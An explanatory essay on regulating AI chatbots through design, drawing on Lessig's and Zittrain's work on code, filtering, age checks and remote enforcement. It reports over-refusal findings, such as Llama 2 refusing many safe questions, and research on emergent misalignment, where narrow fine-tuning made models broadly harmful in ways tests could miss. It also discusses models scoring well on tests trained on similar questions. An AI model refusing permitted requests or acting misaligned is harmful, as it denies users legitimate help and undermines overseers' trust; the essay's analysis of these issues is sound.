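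Li and colleagues dispute that the model takes on a generally evil character. Using the original model's internal representations, they measured how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. The more similar a question was, the more harmful the answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 experiments. Models they had only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. On either account, the effect depends on what the model had already learned as well as on the new examples, so a developer cannot foresee it by reading those examples alone.

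### Changing a disposition

Suppose the operator of the health chatbot decides to make one exception and let the bot tell adults the standard dose of paracetamol. With a keyword rule, a programmer adds a line to the program and can check that its result has changed only for paracetamol. A coding mistake can also have wide effects, as Grimmelmann's missing equals sign shows, but an engineer can trace it to the line that caused it. With a trained model, the operator could add a sentence to the system prompt, but the model may not always follow it. To change the disposition itself, the developer has to train the model again, which may alter its answers on other subjects.

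Even harmless training can do this. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 different characters and answer each question ten times. After training on secure code, the models' answers became 60 percent less consistent on average, although the questions were about morality, not programming. After training on insecure code, consistency fell by 75 percent. Most changes after the secure training were small, usually one point on the answer scale, while the insecure training more often changed answers substantially.

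Further training can undo a change in a model's behaviour surprisingly easily, but not precisely. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in a Qwen model they had trained on risky financial advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared.

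A correction can even make a model's behaviour worse. Drake and Eberstadt tried to push a Qwen model away from its misaligned persona while they trained it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 percent to about 50 percent, and the increase appeared in three separate runs. Pushing the model in random directions did not have this effect.

### Auditing behaviour that nobody specified

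In *When code isn't law: rethinking regulation for artificial intelligence* (2025), Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argue that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit systems like these against rules, as they could with past technologies. They reason that regulating a technology presupposes that somebody has specified how it behaves, so that an inspector can compare its design with the rules. Deep learning, the method behind language models, produces behaviour that emerges from training and that nobody specified. The article shares its main title with Wu's, which was concerned with people who use code to escape the law.

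The premise about regulation fits the coded layers well. An inspector can read the health chatbot's tool permissions to find out whether it can issue prescriptions. But the premise is too strong for regulation in general. The law has always governed people, whose behaviour nobody specified. Regulators also approve medicines because trials show that they work, even when scientists do not fully understand how. A regulator can therefore specify results without specifying the mechanism, but this is much easier for a medicine that treats one condition than for a chatbot that accepts any question.

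The claim that nobody specified the behaviour also needs qualification. It is false of account rules and tool permissions, and only partly true of dispositions, because a developer may have written a detailed specification and trained the model to meet it. Training does not guarantee that the model will meet it, however. Emergent misalignment is good evidence for Judge, Nitzberg and Russell's claim, since a person who writes bad advice about brakes is not specifying a view on bank robbery. They also describe the behaviour as emerging unpredictably, which is harder to defend because Li and colleagues could use the model from before the harmful training to predict which questions would later get the worst answers. But they already knew that this kind of training did damage, and a developer who does not suspect a problem would have no reason to make the prediction.

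Such systems can be audited, though not directly. An auditor can't read the dosing norm off the weights but can test for it statistically, by sending the chatbot many requests and counting the breaches. Suppose the auditor sends 50 barred requests and 5 of them get a dose. The breach rate in the sample is 10 percent, but the true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. A larger sample narrows the range but never gives certainty. If the auditor sent 300 barred requests and none got a dose, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the breach rate is below 1 percent. A service that received a million such requests could still give out thousands of doses.

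These figures also assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when users can rephrase a question until they get an answer. Domingues and colleagues note that measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the choice of questions, the model that grades the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in what they did wrong, which an auditor who reported only that rate would miss.

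Testing can also miss a problem. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues measured no misaligned answers, but the toxic persona was clearly more active inside the model. They propose using such internal signs as an early warning. This is a step towards the direct analysis that Judge, Nitzberg and Russell think impossible, although the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for. Any result, whether from testing the model's answers or examining its internals, also applies only to the version the auditor examined, and the developer's next round of training may change the model.

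So the conclusion holds if an audit has to establish that a system will never break a rule, but not if a measured failure rate is enough. Kolt and colleagues similarly distinguish probabilistic specifications from formal guarantees as levels of assurance that an AI system will comply with the law. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell want to keep the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power. To help contain the risks of today's models, they propose licensing, compulsory disclosure about training data and models, and powers to intervene quickly. They also want governments to support research into provably safe AI designs, and call for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property.

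Until such designs exist, an operator who cannot accept even one breach can sometimes enforce the norm in code, for example by removing the tool that issues prescriptions. This does not work for dosing advice, because the chatbot needs the same words and numbers to explain a leaflet.

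## Governments that regulate people by regulating designers

The operator of the health chatbot chose its own norm about dosing advice. A government could instead require every such operator to adopt a particular norm, and patients would then encounter the government's rule as a feature of the product. Lessig calls this indirect regulation. The law changes another constraint on people, as a cigarette tax does, instead of threatening to punish them. He expected governments to get the best results online by regulating code or the people who write it.

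Telephone wiretaps show how regulating designers differs from ordinary law and from a private design choice. A law against extortion applies directly to callers. When telephone companies switched to digital networks, their design choice had the side effect of making calls harder to tap. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires the companies to design their networks to allow wiretaps. The act imposes no duty on callers, but it changes how easily the police can listen to them.

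Governments can also benefit from designs they never asked for. In 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced cookies, which let an online shop recognise a customer from one page to the next. Lessig (2003) points out in *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law* that cookies also made it easier to track what people did online.

A government can also influence designers without specifying a design. Lessig suggested giving people a property right in data about themselves. Websites could no longer take the data for free, so they would have a reason to adopt software that asks for consent and negotiates terms.

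### Televisions, recorders and encryption

The 1996 telecommunications act that Barlow denounced also required televisions to include the V-chip, which could recognise a programme's rating and block it. Earlier televisions could not distinguish between programmes by content, which made it hard for parents to control what their children watched. Congress left the ratings to the industry, so the government did not itself decide which programmes a child could see. Congress also required makers of digital audio recorders to limit how many times people could make copies of copies.

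The government had less success with encryption. Officials feared that criminals would hide behind unbreakable codes, so they banned the export of strong encryption and tried to make a technology with a government back door the standard, a campaign best known for the Clipper chip. In September 1997, a House committee came within one vote of recommending a law against distributing encryption that law enforcement could not decrypt. Lessig reports that the back-door standard failed, and he was glad it did, but he noted in 2003 that most people still didn't encrypt what they sent.

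One likely reason for the difference is that a telephone network has a few large owners whom a regulator can easily find, whereas anyone with the skill can write an encryption program. Lessig thought browsers were easy to regulate because two companies made 90 percent of them. He made an exception for open code, because users can remove a feature the government has required. Open-weight models are similar, because other people can retrain them to answer questions that their developers trained them to refuse.

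### Hidden responsibility and excessive reach

Lessig had two worries about indirect regulation. The first was that it can hide who is responsible. People who dislike a law can vote against the politicians who passed it, but only if they know that the constraint they face comes from a law.

Lawrence Lessig's main example is *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. The Reagan administration wanted fewer abortions but could not constitutionally ban them. It could have put up signs in the family planning clinics it funded, but patients would have dismissed them as politics. Instead, it barred the clinics' doctors from recommending or discussing abortion as a method of family planning. Doctors who were asked about it were to say that the subject was outside the programme. Many patients would conclude that their own doctor was steering them away from abortion, and would give the message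 more weight because they didn't recognise it as the government's.

A speed bump is obviously meant to regulate drivers, but the low bridges on the way to Long Island's beaches are harder to recognise as policy. Lessig, citing Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, says that Moses built them to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Lessig thought that software, with limits like the one on AOL's chat rooms, offered many more opportunities to hide regulation in design.

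His second worry is that a coded constraint may reach further than its purpose requires. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act penalises people who break the protection on a digital work even if they then use the work in a way that copyright law allows. Congress could have left lawful uses alone by treating breaking the protection as an aggravating factor when someone infringed copyright. A website that has to keep children out needs to check only whether a visitor is a child. If the government encouraged people to carry digital certificates that also gave their name and citizenship, it would make many other kinds of control possible.

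Lessig offered these as principles for any liberal government, whether or not the American constitution contains them. They are a useful test of the rules that governments have begun to make for AI models.

### China's tests for generative AI

China's rules for chatbots apply to the companies that provide them. The current technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process for registering those services. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

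The standard lists 31 risks. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Assessors test a model for these risks by asking it questions.

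| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain a listed risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent free of the risks |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The standard's main requirements include the 90 percent figure. The question bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of assessment methods labeled "for reference". But the main text does require a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

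The 90 percent requirement applies to what the model produces before further processing, so a company has to meet it by training the model rather than by putting a keyword filter between the model and the user. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that human annotators have checked for safety. It also calls for layers of software around the model, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week.

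The limit on wrongful refusals is relevant to Lessig's worry about excessive reach. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. But the answers must still avoid the listed risks, including harm to the national image. A model could answer every question about Chinese history with only the official account, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model answers freely.

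It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates such documents, doubts that companies will follow all the guidelines while rushing to develop new models. CSET (2025) also notes that China's standards body has often waited months to publish the full text of new standards. The body issued this one in April 2025 and posted it online on 30 June.

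### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States has used its position as a customer to influence how developers design language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It criticises, for example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope when users asked for pictures of them. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

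The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect them, because a company that sells a model to both agencies and the public may prefer to train it only once. Like the rule in *Rust*, the order places a condition on federal money.

Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the model's specification or test results. The details came in December, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for:

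- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often describes the training process and known risks
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

They can ask for more if the intended use calls for it, such as the results of political bias tests or an account of any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. They should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

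Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put the guidance into a department-wide policy that May. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, then retreated from the order's wording. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the agency released drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and a final version on 28 September, effective 19 October. The final version drops a ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy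 and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told reporters that the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but did not know what "ideological content" meant. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports both comments and notes that contractors must still provide documents about the dropped principles on request. The GSA has softened the contract, but the executive order behind it remains in force.

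### When compliance is a test result

An inspector can examine the design of a V-chip but has to test a trained model on samples, as with the health chatbot. The Chinese standard relies on samples, which probably affects how companies train their models.

A model passes if it refuses at least 285 of 300 questions sampled at random from those it should refuse. A model that would refuse exactly 95 percent of all such questions would fail more than four times in ten by chance, while a model with a true rate of 97 percent would fail only about once in fifty. A company that wants to be confident of passing therefore has to train past the official threshold. Training a model to refuse some questions also affects how it responds to similar ones, so the extra training may produce refusals that nobody required. The 5 percent limit discourages this only for the kinds of question in the bank, so a high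 refusal rate on some other political topic wouldn't show up in the test. Such a rate also wouldn't prove that the state had demanded the refusals, since they could come from the company's own caution or a side effect of training.

Companies can also do well on a test without doing well elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Algorithmic Regulation* (Fortes, Baquero and Restrepo Amariles, 2022) describes the case of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and temporarily changed the engine's performance to meet emissions rules. Somebody had to write that software, and investigators could look for it. A language model might show a similar gap between test and use without such code or any intention to cheat, because its developer trained it on questions very like those in the test. In their standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and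 the Standardization Administration of China suggest that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if the same questions are used for training and assessment, a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. Assessors can reduce the problem by updating their question banks, which the standard's appendix asks for at least once a month.

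Neutrality is harder to test than refusal because people disagree about the right answer. The Office of Management and Budget mentions pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one speech in favour of a tax cut and one against it, and compare how willing and how persuasive the model is. This can reveal unequal treatment, but a model that refused both requests would look balanced. The order specifically forbids intentional bias, but the test cannot distinguish that from a leaning the model picked up from its pretraining text without anyone choosing it. To find out what the developer intended, an agency has to read the specification and the instructions to raters.

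Much like the patient in *Rust*, a user whose chatbot declines a political question cannot tell whether a government required the refusal, which appears to come from the chatbot or its maker. Anyone could trace the V-chip, by contrast, to an act of Congress. A developer may be unable to trace a particular refusal to particular training examples, but it knows which governments gave it requirements and what it did to meet them. American agencies can already ask vendors for part of this information, though only about changes made for other governments. Requiring developers to tell the public about the changes they made for any government, including their own, would address much of Lessig's first worry, even if nobody could read the weights.

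## Sorting users or filtering content

Many rules for designers, such as the V-chip requirement, aim to keep children away from material that adults may see. Shops can do this with little technology because staff can usually see that a customer is a child. Lessig wrote that a child might try a disguise, such as a false moustache or stilts, but disguises cost money and seldom work. A website in the 1990s, however, received only a request for a page, which looked the same whether it came from a child or an adult.

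Designers can respond by zoning users or filtering content. Zoning admits people based on who they are, such as when a website asks visitors to prove their age. Filtering blocks material based on what it contains, such as when a program on the family computer blocks pages with sexual words.

American law gives children and adults different rights to some speech. *Zoning Speech on the Internet*, which Lessig wrote with the computer scientist Paul Resnick, sorts speech into three classes. Everyone has a right to political speech, and nobody has a right to obscenity or child pornography. The third class is material "harmful to minors", which adults have a right to see and children do not.

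A state may keep such material from children if it does not burden adults too much. *What Things Regulate Speech* (Lessig 1998) argued that, in practice, courts ask whether a law burdens adults more than it has to. In 1995 California made it a crime to sell such material from vending machines that could not check a buyer's age. Adults then had to buy it from a person, who might sneer at them and would probably charge more. Two federal courts upheld the law. Lessig took this to mean that courts accept such burdens when they see no milder way to protect children.

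### The Communications Decency Act

The Communications Decency Act was part of the 1996 telecommunications act that Barlow denounced. According to the Media Coalition, it criminalised knowingly sending minors "obscene or indecent" or "patently offensive" messages. It relied on zoning, because speakers had a defence if they took reasonable and effective steps to screen out children, for instance by asking for an adult identification number.

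The Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). It later said it had done so because Congress had not tailored the act narrowly to its purpose and because less restrictive alternatives, including filtering software, were available. Bruce Ennis, who argued the case for the act's opponents, told the justices that parents could use software to block all or part of the internet.

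Lessig agreed that the act was unconstitutional because its definition of the banned speech was too vague and broad, but he objected to the Court's account of the technology. The government had conceded that every website would need its own identification system, at high cost. Lessig pointed out that a bar has to check identity cards but does not have to issue them, and that companies were already selling adult IDs that worked at many websites. He saw the Court's account as another case of "is-ism". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, came closer to his view. She described the act as an attempt to create adult zones and thought technology might one day make them workable.

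### How PICS worked

The best-known plan for filtering was PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection. The World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body for the web, began work on it in 1995. Products such as SurfWatch already blocked pages on a list that came with the software. PICS separated describing a page from deciding whether to block it.

Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, describe a system in which a rating service publishes its categories and scales, such as one scale for sex and another for violence. Somebody then uses those scales to label a page. In their sample label, a page scores 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. A parent sets the highest score that a child may see in each category, and filtering software blocks any page that exceeds a limit. If the limit for sex is 1, the software blocks the sample page. The parent also decides whether to allow unlabeled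 pages.

Authors could label their own pages, and other people could label them too. For example, the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which monitors hate speech, could label neo-Nazi pages without their publishers' cooperation. The labels could be part of the page, or the software could fetch them from a separate database. PICS supplied only a common format for labels, so a parent could combine labels from one organisation with software from another. Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, gives the example of a parent who installs filter settings recommended by a local church group.

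The filter could also run in several places. A child could get around a filter in the browser by installing another browser. The filter could instead be part of the computer's networking software, or run on a proxy server, a machine that handles web traffic for many computers. An employer or internet provider running a proxy could choose the settings for all its users or let each person choose.

### Lessig's case against general filtering

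Lessig would have preferred Congress to do nothing, but he expected that either Congress would act or the president would push industry into a solution. He therefore compared zoning and filtering by how much speech each would affect.

1. The government has a legitimate interest in keeping children away from material harmful to minors, but not in restricting other lawful speech.
2. Age checks for that material burden only the people who publish it or want to see it. A political website does not have to do anything.
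3. Labels are useful for filtering only if most pages have them. If filters block unlabelled pages, publishers of every kind must label their work or lose readers.
4. Once the labels exist, anyone who controls part of the network can use them to filter any subject, perhaps without users knowing.
5. If one design restricts only speech that the government may restrict, and another also restricts other speech, the government may promote only the narrower design.

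Lessig concluded that Congress could require age checks but could not promote PICS, although the market was free to adopt it. He sketched "CDA 2.0", a replacement for the struck-down act that would ban knowingly distributing harmful material to children and require distributors to verify age, with civil rather than criminal penalties. The Commerce Department would offer cheap digital certificates that proved a person was old enough without revealing their identity to the website.

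PICS's designers described it as neutral because people with any values could write labels. Lessig replied that this neutrality extended to who imposed the filter. A search engine could remove results before users saw them, and the standard did not require it to tell them. The designers had considered requiring such a notice but decided against it. Lessig also warned that cheap labels might tempt governments to filter the web even if they would never have paid to rate it themselves. He gave the example of Taiwan, which was exploring a state-sponsored filter for its internet providers.

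The step about universal labelling was the least certain. Lessig admitted he had not proved that PICS would become a general standard and said he was mapping the consequences if it did.

### The case for letting users choose

Supporters of PICS argued that it left the choice to users, who could turn the filter off. This is a good argument when users control the filter, but they cannot turn off one that their provider runs. Being able to turn off a filter also does not help publishers whose unlabelled pages are blocked by other people's filters.

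They also doubted that zoning would work, because a website may be in another country, beyond the reach of the law that requires the age check. Technology Liberation Front's *Lessig vs Rosen on Net Porn Regulation* (2004) added that someone in government would still have to define "harmful to minors", and that the usual legal test, which relies on community standards, fits a global network badly. Lessig had accepted that foreign websites would weaken age checks, but preferred this to general filtering. His proposal did not solve the problem of definition either. He expected some cases to be easy, such as self-described adult sites, and others to be harder, such as chat rooms.

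Resnick argued that a government could censor the web without PICS by giving internet providers a list of forbidden addresses, and that labels would add little. He expected PICS to help individuals more, because they benefited from combining labels and software from different sources. But he conceded that making controls easier to impose would lead to more of them. In particular, without PICS, a government would have found it difficult to require filtering based on private organisations' labels, which was Lessig's worry about Taiwan.

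The lawyer Mike Godwin thought critics should attack harmful uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Lessig answered that people should also criticise a design if a safer one would do the same job. He wrote that if someone could cheaply make bullets that bounced off children, blaming only the people who fire ordinary bullets would be no defence of those bullets.

Publishers never labelled enough of the web for PICS to become the general filter Lessig feared. Governments still built large national filters, but they could do so with lists of addresses and keywords, as Resnick had said. Lessig was right to worry about filtering upstream of the user, though it depended less on labels than he expected.

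### Filters in public libraries

Lessig also criticised the filters already on sale. Their makers kept the lists of blocked sites secret, and the software made crude mistakes. One program, CyberSitter, deleted controversial words, so that "President Clinton opposes homosexual marriage" became "President Clinton opposes marriage". Other programs blocked sites about AIDS, vegetarianism or the faults of blocking software.

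Lessig expected the courts to stop public libraries from using such filters widely. Libraries had a tradition of giving readers access to every point of view, but they had also always selected their books. He thought the courts would favor the tradition of access, because blocking a website was more like removing a book than deciding not to buy one.

Congress tested this with the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000. It requires libraries that take certain federal money for internet access to install filters that block obscene images and child pornography, as well as images harmful to minors when children use the computers. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the act 6–3. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's choice not to stock pornography and noted that adults could ask a librarian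 to unblock a site. Justice David Souter dissented, comparing filtering to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. The decision went against Lessig's prediction, although the dissent reasoned much as he had.

Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2002) had measured such filters' errors the year before in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They imitated teenagers' searches for health information and pornography, classified the sites they found, and tried to open them through seven filtering products at different settings.

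| Filter setting | Health sites wrongly blocked, on average | Pornographic sites blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4 percent | 87 percent |
| Intermediate | 5 percent | 90 percent |
| Most restrictive | 24 percent | 91 percent |

The filters' strictest settings blocked about 17 times as many health sites as the loosest, but only slightly more pornography. Even the loosest settings blocked about a tenth of the health sites found by some sex-related searches, such as those for condoms. The results support Lessig's complaint about excessive blocking, but they show that a library could avoid most of it by choosing looser settings.

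### Age checks after Paxton

The Supreme Court returned to zoning in 2025, when it upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors (Lennett and Lima-Strong, 2025, *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*). The majority found that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

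The justices disagreed about how strictly to review the law. Justice Clarence Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needed an important interest and a suitably tailored law. Justice Elena Kagan wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, because Texas was using content as the basis for restricting speech that adults have a right to see. Thomas called proof of age a "modest burden". SCOTUSblog reports that he also said pornographic sites and other industries already used the verification methods that Texas required.

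This last point supports Lessig's criticism of *Reno*. Age checks that had looked unworkable in 1997 were ordinary products by 2025. But Texas left out the part of his plan that protected privacy. The ABA Journal reports that users can prove their age with government ID or transactional data. Kagan warned that a website might sell this information or hackers might steal it. The 19th (2025) reports that she therefore found an online check more worrying than briefly showing a card in person. The privacy group EPIC said in *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025) that the decision gave legislatures too little reason to require methods that protect privacy.

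The one-third threshold is also crude. A site with 30 percent harmful material does not have to check anyone's age, while a site with 40 percent must check every visitor's, including those who want only the other 60 percent.

### Refusals by chatbots

A chatbot that declines a request because of its subject does something like filtering. As with filters, a company usually decides what to block, and it can block too much or too little. Lessig noted that no court reviews a private company's decision to block a website, though one might if a government censored the site. Courts generally do not review a chatbot's refusals either.

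A filter blocks a page that already exists, so the page's author can complain, a reader can open it on another computer, and a researcher can read it and judge whether the filter was wrong. When a chatbot refuses a request, there is no written answer to examine, so researchers have to judge the request instead.

*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests whether AI models refuse safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. It includes 250 such questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused about another 22 percent. It refused far fewer without that prompt.

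The researchers chose questions likely to confuse Llama 2, so its 38 percent refusal rate does not apply to ordinary requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of about 80,000 prompts, written with help from language models. Models that rejected more harmful prompts generally also rejected more harmless ones, much as the stricter library filters blocked more health sites. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of this trade-off than of how often today's chatbots refuse.

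Developers have also tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a training method called "safe completions". Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. The new method scores the model's answer instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. One of OpenAI's examples was a question about how much current ignites a firework. The person asking might be preparing a display or building a bomb, so the model withholds the exact figures but explains how to find safe guidance.

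A partial answer is usually more useful than a refusal, and a web filter that blocks whole pages cannot offer one. But partial answers make over-refusal harder to count, because researchers have to decide how much the model should have included. They may also make it harder for users to notice. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but a cautious answer with an unmarked omission can look complete, like CyberSitter's sentence about Clinton.

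### Estimating a user's age

Chatbot companies have also returned to zoning. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18, and began introducing the system on consumer accounts in January 2026. The system uses signs such as the account's age, when a person is active and how they use the service. Users it classifies as minors get a version with tighter limits on subjects such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age, for example with a selfie. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and barred people under 18 from open-ended chats.

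ChatGPT's system combines zoning with filtering by using an estimate of the user's age to select a refusal policy. It can therefore make both kinds of error. An adult may be refused an answer because the system misclassifies them as a child or because the model wrongly classifies the request as unsafe. A teenager who passes for an adult is protected only by the model's ordinary refusals.

Lessig's case for zoning does not easily extend to estimating age from behaviour, because it depended on age checks not affecting the rest of the internet. Such a system has to monitor people's ordinary use of the service, including that of adults who never ask for anything unsuitable for children. The certificate he proposed would prove a person's age without this monitoring, and a chatbot could wait to ask for it until someone requested such material.

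## Enforcement without exceptions, and the gaps in AI safeguards

OpenAI runs ChatGPT and can change it at any time, so it could add age estimation to existing accounts. Makers of some household devices had gained a similar power by the 2000s. In a chapter of his 2008 book on the future of the internet, the American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain examined what this meant for law enforcement.

### Products that stay connected to their makers

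Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, uses the term "tethered appliance" for a device that is easy to use and hard to tinker with, and that its maker can change remotely after selling it. His examples include the iPhone, game consoles and the TiVo, a digital video recorder. An old-fashioned toaster stayed as it was when it was bought, but a tethered appliance can later gain or lose features. Zittrain concludes that people in effect rent such products, even if they have paid the full price.

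People defeated digital rights management by installing programs on their personal computers that got around the restrictions, but the owner of a tethered appliance usually can't do this. A government that wants to control what people do with millions of these devices therefore only has to influence the maker. Zittrain calls the result "perfect enforcement", meaning that the law is enforced thoroughly, whether or not it is a good law.

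He distinguishes three forms. In preemption, the maker designs the product so that the unwanted conduct cannot happen. Owners of Microsoft's Zune music player, for example, could send each other songs, but a received song would play only three times or for three days. In a specific injunction, the maker has to change products that people already own, for instance by deleting one defamatory programme from every recorder that holds it. In surveillance, the maker uses its connection to the product to find out what people do. TiVo could calculate that viewers had replayed one moment of the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show three times as often as any other. At least once, the FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to turn on the microphones in a car's built-in assistance system.

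### The order to disable video recorders

Zittrain's main example of a specific injunction comes from a patent suit that TiVo filed in 2004 against EchoStar, a satellite television company. The suit concerned receivers that could record one part of a broadcast while playing back another. In 2006 a Texas jury decided that the receivers infringed TiVo's patent. Judge David Folsom then ordered EchoStar to stop selling them and to disable the recording function "in all but 192,708 units" that customers already had.

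Courts have long been able to order the destruction of infringing goods, such as fake Rolexes, but officers normally seize them from warehouses rather than search buyers' homes. EchoStar could have disabled the receivers in its customers' homes with a single update, because they regularly contacted the company for new software. Millions of recorders faced a shutdown, according to the Benton Institute's *Appeals Court Affirms That Dish Must Disable DVRs In TiVo Case*, although the exact number never became public.

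The shutdown did not happen. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, suspended the order during EchoStar's first appeal. Meanwhile, EchoStar wrote new software meant to avoid the patent and sent it to customers' receivers over the same connection. EchoStar claimed that 15 engineers had spent 8,000 hours on the work, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (2010). Folsom still found EchoStar in contempt of court because he read the order as requiring it to disable all recording on those receivers, whether or not the new software infringed.

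The full Federal Circuit upheld that finding by seven votes to five in April 2011, along with a $90 million sanction. Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases* (2011) explains that the dissenting judges thought EchoStar could reasonably read the order as covering only the infringing software. The majority replied that EchoStar should have objected to the order's breadth in its first appeal. The companies settled twelve days after the ruling. EchoStar (2011) announced that it and its sister company DISH Network had agreed to pay TiVo $500 million and that all the injunctions would end. Courthouse News reports that EchoStar had never disabled the recorders.

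The case shows that a court will order a company to disable products in people's homes, but it is weaker evidence that companies will carry out such orders. EchoStar could also use the connection that made the order practical to keep the recorders working. Its customers, who were not parties to the case, kept their recorders because EchoStar had its own reasons to resist and enough money to settle. A smaller company might have disabled the recorders.

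### Orwell's books on the Kindle

In 2009, Amazon deleted books from customers' Kindle e-book readers without a court order. On 17 July, some owners found that their copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* had disappeared. Amazon explained that a company without the rights to the books had added them to the Kindle store through a self-service system. When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed them from its store and from customers' devices, and refunded the price. Its terms of service had promised buyers a "permanent copy", the Taipei Times (2009) reported. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old who was reading *1984* for a summer assignment, also lost his notes.

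Amazon soon called the deletions a bad idea, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised within about a week. Gawronski sued. Under a settlement filed that September, Amazon promised not to delete or modify works on Kindles in the United States, with four exceptions. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) quotes them:

- the user consents
- the user asks for a refund or fails to pay
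- a court or regulator orders the change
- the change is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network, for example from harmful code.

The settlement limited when Amazon could remove e-books that people had bought, but Amazon kept the ability to do so. A court could still order it to remove a book, which was the kind of case that had worried Zittrain. He had written the year before that courts might one day have passages cut from e-books that people had already bought.

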